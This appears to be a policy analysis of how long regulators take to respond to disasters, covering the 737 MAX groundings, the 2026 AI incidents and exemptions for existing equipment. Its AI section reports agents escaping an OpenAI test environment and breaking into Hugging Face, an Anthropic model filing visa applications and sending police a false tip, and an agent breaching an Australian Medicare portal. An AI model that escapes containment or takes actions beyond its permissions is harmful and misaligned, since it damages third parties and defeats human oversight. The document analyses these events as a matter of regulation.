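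The FAA followed this emergency route after the Lion Air crash. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (published December 6, 2018), it found good cause to skip prior comment because the fault could make a plane hit the ground. Airlines had three days to add new instructions to the flight manual. The FAA estimated this would take one hour of work per plane, or $3,825 for all 45 MAX planes registered in the United States. It described the directive as "interim action".

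The instructions told pilots to follow the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure, which includes switching off the motor that moves the stabilizer. They were to do this if the stabilizer moved without their command and they also saw one of nine other signs, such as disagreement between the airspeed displays. MCAS itself stayed the same, so if the sensor failed, the software would still push the nose down, and the pilots would have to recognize the problem and respond in time.

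FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator, long enough to lose a real plane. In its final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, the Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA.

The directive also did not mention MCAS, which most MAX pilots had never heard of. An early draft had named the system, but the FAA removed the reference. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later said an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots when they needed to recognize a runaway stabilizer quickly. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". She said its list of signs was too long to help pilots identify an MCAS failure, which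 also looked different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The directive required no training on telling the two failures apart.

The directive did not name MCAS, but that probably mattered less than the failure to change the software. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, three days after the directive, and newspapers reported on it within two days. Airlines therefore had four months to tell their pilots about it before the Ethiopian crash. Better training might have helped, but pilots would still have had to catch a failure that a redesign could prevent.

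### The risk estimate of December 2018

On December 3, 2018, the FAA estimated how dangerous the MAX would be if Boeing never changed the software. Even assuming that the directive was in force and that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly when MCAS misfired, the FAA projected more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reported that the risk was more than twice the level in the FAA's guidelines.

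A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the estimate on December 11. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing redesigned MCAS. The FAA expected the redesign to take until July 2019, while Boeing was aiming for April 12, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The second crash happened about a month before Boeing's target date.

The FAA's prediction of fifteen crashes covered 30 years and an expected fleet of 4,800 planes, but fewer than 400 MAX planes were in service before the second crash. If every plane carried the same risk each year, the prediction implied a chance of a few percent that another MAX would crash before July 2019. That may explain why the FAA thought it could wait, although even a small chance of losing a full airliner is serious.

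The calculation depended heavily on the assumed pilot failure rate of one in 100, which the committee thought was far too optimistic given the simulator test. The Columbian reported that the National Academies later reviewed the FAA's method at the request of Congress and called for better data on how crews actually perform. The number of people exposed was also growing, because Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX planes between the two crashes.

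The committee could not determine which senior officials knew about the estimate, because the FAA refused to answer. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, told investigators that he was not familiar with the estimate's details. He defended the decision to wait by saying that pilots were part of the plane's safety design. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two leading members of the committee as a "one-off".

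The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2023 that the FAA's response to the crashes was consistent with its process for assessing risk, according to the news site HSToday. That process relies heavily on engineers' judgment. If the inspector general is right, following the process more closely would not have prevented the second crash.

### Grounding and redesign

On March 11, 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA announced that it had no data to justify any action. By March 12, regulators in countries including China, Britain and Australia had grounded the MAX. That day an FAA engineer drafted a new risk analysis, which put the danger at more than 13 times the level in the guidelines. Shepardson of Reuters reported that an FAA official noted the analysis suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days. The engineer did not finish the analysis,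 and managers did not review it, because the agency lacked detailed flight data.

That evening the acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said there was still no basis for grounding the plane. He reversed the decision the next day, after new evidence pointed to similarities between the crashes. The FAA grounded the MAX with an emergency order, which stopped flights instead of changing how pilots flew. A US grounding order in late 2018 would not have bound Ethiopian Airlines, but other regulators would probably have followed the FAA, which had certified the plane.

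In November 2018 a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the MCAS fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish", but it took almost two years. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists seven safety issues that the agency identified with help from foreign regulators and independent reviewers. Boeing also had to test a new software design that used two flight control computers at the same time.

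The FAA (2020) replaced its 2018 directive with a new one on November 20, 2020. Before a MAX could carry passengers again, its operator had to install new flight control and display software, reroute wiring to the stabilizer, test the sensors and make a test flight. Both directives were the same kind of legal order, so the first was weak because of what the FAA had chosen to require.

The grounding also gave Boeing a stronger reason to finish revising the software. Between the crashes it could sell planes with the old software, but once the MAX was grounded, airlines could not fly it until the FAA was satisfied. The drilling moratorium had put similar pressure on oil companies.

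### The 2020 certification act

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying a plane on its behalf. It had reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing. Insurance Journal reported that the agency's certification engineers did not examine the system in detail until after the Lion Air crash.

In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could activate at lower speeds. Key FAA engineers later said they had not known about this. On the day Boeing approved the change, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

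An FAA office in Seattle reviewed this history in early 2019. Its draft report found assumptions that the agency and Boeing could improve, but no violation of the rules. The House committee argued that if Boeing had complied with the rules and the plane was still unsafe, the certification process needed repair. This was the best argument for a new statute, because stricter enforcement of the old rules would not have been enough.

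The 2020 Act restricted the FAA's delegation to manufacturers. Before the FAA lets a manufacturer approve a critical system on a large airliner, the agency must review the assumptions about how people will respond to that system. For MCAS, these would have included the four-second reaction time. The FAA must also approve each employee a large manufacturer selects to do certification work.

The Act's disclosure requirements also address the problems with MCAS by making manufacturers tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. The Act also ordered the FAA to reconsider how it certifies new versions of existing models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025). Boeing had presented MCAS to the agency as a modification of an older 737 system, which made it seem less important.

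### The crew-alerting deadline

In both crashes, the faulty sensor set off several warnings at once, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong. The Act therefore barred the FAA from approving new airliner designs without a modern alerting system that helps the crew deal with warnings. The ban took effect on December 27, 2022, two years after the signing.

Boeing was developing further versions of the MAX, and their approval took longer than expected. If the FAA did not certify them in time, they would need a different alerting system from the MAX planes already in service. Boeing and its customers wanted all versions to have the same system. This could also be safer, because pilots who switch between versions could confuse two sets of warnings. But the same reasoning could justify keeping an outdated system on every future version of an old plane.

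Congress settled the matter in a spending law that President Biden signed two days after the deadline. The law exempted any design whose manufacturer had applied for certification before December 27, 2020. In return, every MAX, including those already delivered, must get improved alerts and a way for pilots to silence certain warnings that might distract them. The original requirement would have brought a larger improvement to the new versions but done nothing for the planes already flying.

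### The rules after the Act

The FAA was late even with simple tasks under the Act. Congress gave it 60 days to issue a policy on how manufacturers can appeal certification decisions, but the policy took effect on January 1, 2023, about 22 months late. The Senate Commerce Committee asked the inspector general to find out what the agency had done in the meantime to make such disputes transparent.

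The most important new rule requires manufacturers to have safety management systems, which a rule adopted after the Colgan Air crash already required of airlines. The FAA published the new rule on April 26, 2024, three years and four months after the Act, and gave manufacturers additional time to comply. That May, Congress ordered the FAA to ensure that the requirements suit companies of different sizes. *Testimony Of FAA Before The U.S. House Of Representatives Committee On Transportation* (Baker, Mcintosh and Heibeck) reports that in 2025 the FAA was still overseeing how Boeing put its system into practice. The lag from the Lion Air crash to compliance with this rule is therefore longer than five and a half years.

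By 2026 the FAA was also trying to make certification cheaper and faster. On June 26 it proposed new standards for large airplanes and their engines, which the Department of Transportation described in a notice as "deregulatory and relieving". The FAA would need to issue fewer exemptions and fewer special conditions, the requirements it writes for a design's unusual features. This need not make planes less safe if the general standards cover those features equally well. The agency later extended the comment period.

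### Later problems with the MAX

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. The FAA grounded planes of that model "within hours" and kept them on the ground until it had approved detailed inspections. Unlike the 2018 directive, this stopgap kept passengers off the planes until mechanics had checked for the defect. The FAA also refused to let Boeing expand MAX production until it had fixed its quality problems.

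The grounding did not fix the FAA's supervision of Boeing's factories. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* concluded that those processes were not effective.

The FAA did not ground the MAX after two incidents in 2023 in which engine trouble caused smoke. The inspector general found that the agency had followed its policy, but warned that pilots remained "vulnerable" to the same problem without better guidance, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. A permanent fix was still pending, and Boeing kept building planes that would need it.

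## The AI incidents of 2026 and the legal response so far

The FAA could ground the 737 MAX three days after the second crash because it had certified the plane, but no American agency certifies AI models. When AI agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, federal officials had to rely on powers meant for other purposes or ask the companies to cooperate. By December 4, 2026, Congress had passed no law in response, six companies had made voluntary promises to the White House, and California had sued the developer. The response is still under way, so most of the lags in this case cannot be measured yet.

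### The July break-in

AI agents are programs, built on AI models, that carry out tasks such as writing code or using websites with little supervision. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody is known to have been hurt. Rozen (2026) reported on July 23, in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, that OpenAI had disclosed the break-in days earlier. The table measures lags from July 23, so they are a few days too short.

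| Date | Step | Time from July 23, 2026 | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Draft of the later FRONTIER Act | Before the break-in | None |
| June 12 | Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Before the break-in | Bound Anthropic until July 1 |
| July 23 | House bill on shutdown powers | 0 days | None unless passed |
| September 29 | White House accord with AI companies | 68 days | Voluntary |
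| October 9 | White House task force demands incident reports | 78 days | Unclear, no stated penalty |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 116 days | None without a court order or settlement |
| November 19 | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | 119 days | None unless passed |
| December 31 | Companies due to have hired outside auditors | 161 days | Voluntary |

One could also measure the time from May or June, when incidents occurred that AI companies disclosed later. The public did not know about them at the time, so it could not have pressed for a law in response.

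### The shutdown bill and the September talks

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Rozen reports that the department could step in when a model took a risky action its developer had not intended.

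This would let the government order AI systems shut down, as the Interior Department could halt offshore drilling in 2010. But officials would need to know that something had gone wrong before they could act, so the power would depend on companies reporting incidents quickly.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already released a draft of another bill on June 4, seven weeks before Lieu's. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft's most disputed provision, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The bill, later called the FRONTIER Act, would also have made large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks.

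The FRONTIER Act seems to have lacked a provision addressing the kind of failure that happened in July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted to add one and move the bill through committee in September. Congress made a similar addition to the 1938 drug bill after the poisonings, but the 2026 bill stalled. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor as of September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

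Pressure on Congress rose in early September, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Five days later, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were still working on a bill and had not released the text. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no proposal with enough support to pass. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was involved in the talks, but Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, was not. She opposed any deal that overrode state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard.

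Two other Senate proposals were narrower. A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would direct the Energy Department to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. The two senators asked Senate leaders for a vote, citing the recent break-ins by AI agents (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a kill switch controlled by companies instead of the government. He planned to seek unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Kennedy called a broader AI bill impossible before the November elections and probably afterward too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

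The main obstacles were political. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

Trump was right that some existing laws apply, as the Commerce Department had shown in June, but those laws fit the July break-in poorly. Federal hacking law, for example, mostly punishes intentional access, and a company whose agents escape from a test can argue that it did not intend the access. In a September 16 letter, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups, including ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked the Senate for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that voluntary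 commitments would cover only what the companies allowed (ARI 2026).

### The three bills after the election

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, still wanted to pass the shutdown bill before then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On November 19, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that its founders cited the Hugging Face break-in and similar escapes by Anthropic's models. The same day, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline of what became the SAFE AI Act (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

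By December 4 there were three main proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both bills leave the testing to independent organizations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, even internal. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a description that closely fits the Hugging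 Face break-in.

The draft SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The center could decide not to use that power. The FDA had similar discretion over conditions for drug trials in 1962.

Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after enactment. If the new Congress passed the bill in its first week and Trump signed it immediately, they would start in July 2028, nearly two years after the break-in. Hashim and colleagues consider that far too long given how quickly AI is advancing. It is short compared with earlier cases, since the EPA gave chemical plants three years to comply after it finally published its rule. But the companies would have to meet safety standards the government has yet to write, so 18 months may be the minimum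 wait. A new regulator also needs money and staff, and the Chemical Safety Board took more than seven years to open after Congress created it.

The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the bill passes, that power could be the main federal protection for the first year and a half, or longer if the standards are late.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a large change from the draft of June 4. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending in early January. A later version would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

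### Export controls in June

The strongest federal action of 2026 came on June 12, before the July break-in, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this was part of a wider change that has produced a licensing system in practice. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

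The export controls bound Anthropic for 19 days, while OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best models.

Congress wrote the export laws to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign countries, not to ensure that companies test AI safely, but the laws let the government act quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the general basis for the department's controls on commercial technology, exempts most decisions under it from notice-and-comment rulemaking and from ordinary court review. Anthropic would therefore have had more trouble challenging the action than the boat companies that stopped the first drilling moratorium in 2010.

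The June withdrawal came before the July break-in, so it can't count as a response to the break-in. The withdrawal does show that the government could have acted within days in July if it had judged the danger serious enough and export law had covered it. It is hard to predict whether the government would act that quickly again. The FAA publishes its airworthiness directives, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

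### The White House accord and its deadlines

After the break-in, the administration relied mainly on agreements. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that included independent audits and protections against models accessing systems without permission. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) described the accord's standards as voluntary. The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). He then created a task force to coordinate federal policy, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

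On October 9, Anthropic told the SI Force about incidents it had discovered in late September. One of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide.

The SI Force replied that all AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, pointed out that the statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement. It cited the president's decision to set up the SI Force and a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, but no statute that requires companies to report. The SI Force addressed its demand to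 the whole industry, but a memorandum would not normally bind a company that had not signed it. The SI Force was also so new that Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported its adoption of a charter about a week later.

The White House published the accord's first deadlines on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the six companies that agreed to them: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

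These deadlines are much earlier than any in the bills. If the companies keep their promises, they will have auditors a little over five months after the break-in. The NRC also started with promises after Three Mile Island, but within months it turned the late ones into binding orders. The SI Force has not announced a similar step, and it lacks the power over companies that licensing gave the NRC.

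The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the SI Force, might provide some enforcement. It can act against companies that mislead consumers, including by breaking public promises. But it would have to bring a case against each company and show that the broken promise had misled consumers.

### California's lawsuit and SB 53

California sued OpenAI on November 16, nearly four months after the break-in became public. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit needs no new statute. It doesn't bind anyone yet, but a court could eventually order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, although other developers might change their practices to avoid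 being sued.

California also had a statute on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

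SB 53 had therefore been in force for nearly seven months when the break-in became public, so counting it as a response would produce a negative lag. The law also does not clearly cover this kind of incident. As enacted, it treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that a break-in during a cybersecurity test met neither condition. A state can close such a gap by amending its definition, which should take less time than creating a new reporting system.

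### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union has completed one response to an AI scandal that did not involve agents. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images. On January 26, as a stopgap, the European Commission opened an investigation of X alone under the Digital Services Act, which was already in force.

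The lasting measure bans AI systems that make such "nudification" images or child sexual abuse material. The EU put the ban in the Digital Omnibus, which amends the 2024 AI Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban began to apply on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). From the first days of January, the EU took just under seven months to put the law in force and eleven months to require companies to comply.

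The amendment entered into force four days after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, but like SB 53, it was not a response to Hugging Face. It passed quickly partly through luck, because the Parliament and the member states could add the ban to a bill they were already negotiating. The Commission had proposed that bill, the Omnibus, in November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. A separate proposal would probably have taken longer.

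### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In November the government was still planning its response, so the time from the incident to a law or binding rule cannot be measured yet.

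Counting from June, the Australian response had taken about five months by November, but officials did not know about the breach for roughly the first three. September is therefore the fairer starting date for judging how fast the government acted, while June is better for measuring how long patients' data went without new protection. A rule requiring companies to report a breach within 15 days of discovering it could have shortened the gap between the two dates, if it had covered foreign developers and OpenAI had noticed the breach promptly.

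## Why existing equipment and products get extra time

The Oil Pollution Act required double hulls on new tankers almost immediately, but some single-hull tankers could keep operating for another 24 years. Drugs already on sale in 1962 and reactors already licensed in 1979 got easier terms than new ones. Economists call such rules "vintage-differentiated" because a product's obligations depend on when it entered the market. These rules are common in American law, and Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, finds them in regulation of air and water pollution, workplace safety, car safety and buildings.

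In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to create a permit program called New Source Review. In practice, the program forced large new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

### The reasons for extra time

The most common argument for extra time is cost. Congress exempted existing plants partly because installing pollution controls is cheaper during construction than afterward (Hsu 2006). An old plant also has fewer years left to recover the expense.

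Owners can also argue that they relied on the old rules. If a company builds a factory that meets every current standard, it seems unfair to demand a different factory five years later. Huber replies in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (2011) that this argument would rule out any legal change if taken to its extreme. It is also unclear when reliance begins, since a company may have spent money planning a factory it has not yet built. And if the government always protects existing factories, companies have little reason to build ones that would meet stricter future standards.

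The argument that immediate compliance could cause shortages is harder to dismiss. Huber imagines a law requiring every car on the road to meet the latest emissions standards by next January 1. Garages could not convert them all in time, so many people would have no car. The NRC faced a smaller version of this problem in 1980, when it gave extra time to some reactors in regions that were short of electricity.

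The last reason is political. Owners of existing equipment know what a rule will cost them and can organize against it, while most future buyers of new equipment don't yet know they will be buyers. Stavins cites California car owners, who successfully fought proposals in the 1960s to make them retrofit their cars. Established companies may even welcome strict standards for new plants, because the standards make it more expensive for competitors to enter the market. Environmental groups often accept exemptions for existing equipment in order to get a law passed at all.

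Huber thinks politics explains the generosity of these exemptions better than fairness or efficiency does. Some exemptions may still have been justified, because the alternative may have been no law. But an exemption can be hard to remove later. *Billboards and Big Utilities* (Varadarajan, 2003) describes a bill that Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont introduced in 1998, which would have given old power plants ten years to meet the requirements for new ones. Congress did not pass it, although the exemption was already 21 years old.

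### How exemptions keep old equipment in use

An exemption delays the benefits of a rule and can also lead owners to keep old equipment longer than they would have without the rule.

Stavins explains this with a simple model. A machine becomes more expensive to maintain as it ages, and a competitive firm retires it when its annual maintenance costs as much as it earns in a year. A standard that applies only to new machines raises their price. Firms buy fewer of them, so output falls and the price of that output rises until new machines are worth buying again. Owners of old machines get the same higher price for their output without paying for the standard, so they can afford more years of maintenance.

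For example, suppose a machine costs $1,000 and earns $100 a year before maintenance. Annual maintenance costs start at zero and rise by $5 each year. Ignoring interest, the owner retires the machine after 20 years, when maintenance reaches $100 a year and the machine has just recovered its purchase price. Now suppose a new standard adds $210 to the price of new machines. They break even only if annual earnings before maintenance rise to $110. At that level, owners of old machines keep them for 22 years.

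In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht estimated this effect, now named after him, for the stricter 1981 limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides from new cars. As Stavins reports, Gruenspecht calculated that the limits reduced new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. Because drivers kept older, dirtier cars, total carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the new limits. Hydrocarbon emissions rose by up to 2 percent, while nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990, however, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5 percent below the level without the new limits, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15 percent below.

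Later research also suggests that the effect only partly offsets the benefits of car standards. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from fuel economy standards are lost because people keep used cars longer.

The effect should be larger for power plants, which last much longer than cars. In 1977 lawmakers assumed that the exempt plants would close after a normal working life of about 30 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to the working paper *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). That alone doesn't show that the exemption kept them open, since lawmakers may have underestimated how long boilers last. The paper therefore compares exempt boilers with boilers that had to meet the 1977 requirements,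 adjusting for age, size, location and other sulfur rules, including state limits from a new dataset.

In the published version of the study, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) found that the exemption made a boiler 60 percent less likely to retire in a given year, a reduction of 2.4 percentage points. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. They estimated that the extra sulfur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, and described this estimate as conservative.

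Together, the two retirement figures imply that about 4 percent of boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, compared with 1.6 percent with it. At constant rates, half of the boilers would have retired after 17 years without the exemption and after 43 years with it. This is only a rough guide, because boilers become more likely to retire as they age. The estimated effect also depends on how well the adjustments account for other differences between old and new boilers.

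Earlier evidence on emissions was mixed. Stavins describes a study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue which found that regulation had increased the age of power plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. But it mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. This may be because coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient by the 1970s, so newer ones weren't necessarily cleaner.

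Exempt equipment can cause most of the harm long after a law appears to have addressed the problem. According to Varadarajan, old sources, particularly coal plants, still produced about two thirds of US sulfur dioxide emissions in the early 2000s. Cars show the same pattern, but without a permanent gap between two groups of owners. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* (Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, 2023) reports that new American cars emit over 99 percent less pollution per mile than new cars did in the 1960s, and attributes at least half of the decline to exhaust standards. Yet in Colorado's 2014 inspection data, vehicles more than ten years old produced 70 to 80 percent of the air pollution from cars.

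### Measuring the whole delay

The compliance lag is the same whether most owners comply in the first year or wait until the final week, and it excludes permanently exempt equipment. An average over all the equipment avoids both problems.

Let c(t) be the share of equipment that meets the new standard t years after the disaster, counting exempt equipment as not meeting it. The average lag is the area between c(t) and 1:

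average lag = ∫₀^∞ [1 − c(t)] dt

For a fixed stock of equipment, this is the average number of years a piece stays in use after the disaster without meeting the standard. The delay for each piece ends when it is upgraded or retired.

Suppose a law passes one year after a disaster. No equipment complies until year 6, and the share that complies then rises evenly to 100% in year 20. The first six years add 6 to the area. The next 14 years add half of 14, or 7, because on average half of the equipment still falls short. The average lag is therefore 13 years, compared with an enactment lag of one year and a compliance lag of 20.

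Data are rarely complete enough to calculate an exact average lag, but a single count can give a minimum. According to the National Academies, 432 large coal boilers, or 56 percent of the total, had controls for neither sulfur dioxide nor nitrogen oxides in 2004, 27 years after the 1977 amendments. If the share without controls had never been lower before then, the average lag up to 2004 was at least 0.56 × 27, or about 15 years. The calculation starts from the amendments because no single disaster prompted them. The true figure is higher because many of the 432 boilers kept running after 2004 and the calculation treats the other 44 percent as if they had complied immediately.

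The measure can still understate the remaining danger if the worst equipment complies last. In Colorado, for example, vehicles more than 15 years old produced 30 to 50 percent of the air pollution from cars but only 10 percent of the carbon dioxide, which indicates how much fuel they burned. Where the data allow, c(t) is better defined as the share of the original hazard that has been eliminated.

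### Designs that shorten the delay

The table changes one feature of the illustrative example at a time. The numbers show how the arithmetic works and are not forecasts.

| Design | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Original example, with compliance rising evenly from year 6 to year 20 | 13 years |
| Final date moved forward to year 15 | 10.5 years |
| Phase-in starts in year 2 and still ends in year 20 | 11 years |
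| Fee on old equipment brings half into compliance by year 10 and the rest by year 20 | 11.5 years |
| One fifth of equipment exempt, retiring evenly between years 20 and 40 | 16.4 years |

A fixed final date limits how long owners can keep old equipment running. An exemption can instead end when a specified event occurs. Under the Clean Air Act, that event was a major modification of the plant, and owners could avoid making one or dispute that they had. According to court documents cited by Bialek and colleagues, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so much by the late 1980s that they were often or always out of service. Instead of closing the plants, the company replaced or redesigned parts of its boilers between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the entire generating unit.

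Better rules about which changes end a plant's exemption can't easily fix this. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that owners have even more reason to keep old plants if they can modernize them without meeting the new standard. But strict rules can discourage useful repairs. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram) found some evidence that owners invested less in old plants when they risked losing the exemption, though this had no discernible effect on operating costs.

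A trigger can also depend on the regulator. A federal waste law let existing hazardous waste sites operate under looser standards until the EPA decided on their permits. Thousands of applications created a backlog, so the looser standards lasted for years. The FDA's reviews of older drugs had a similar weakness.

The rules for underground fuel tanks set a deadline instead. Owners had to upgrade or close existing tanks by December 22, 1998, or face fines of up to $11,000 a day, and a public fund helped those who could not afford the work. Huber cites a 2001 GAO estimate that more than a quarter of tanks still did not comply with the rules. Some states had not kept up their inspections. The Clean Water Act originally gave factories until July 1983 to meet a second, stricter set of limits, but Congress later extended the deadline to March 1989.

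Interim duties reduce the danger while old equipment remains in use. Huber observes that new rules on liability, disclosure and fees usually apply to everyone at once, as the Oil Pollution Act's higher liability for shipowners did. An interim duty doesn't change the share of equipment that meets the final standard, so the average lag stays the same. But if a duty starting in year 2 of the example removed 30 percent of the hazard from old equipment, the average delay in removing the hazard would fall from 13 years to 9.7.

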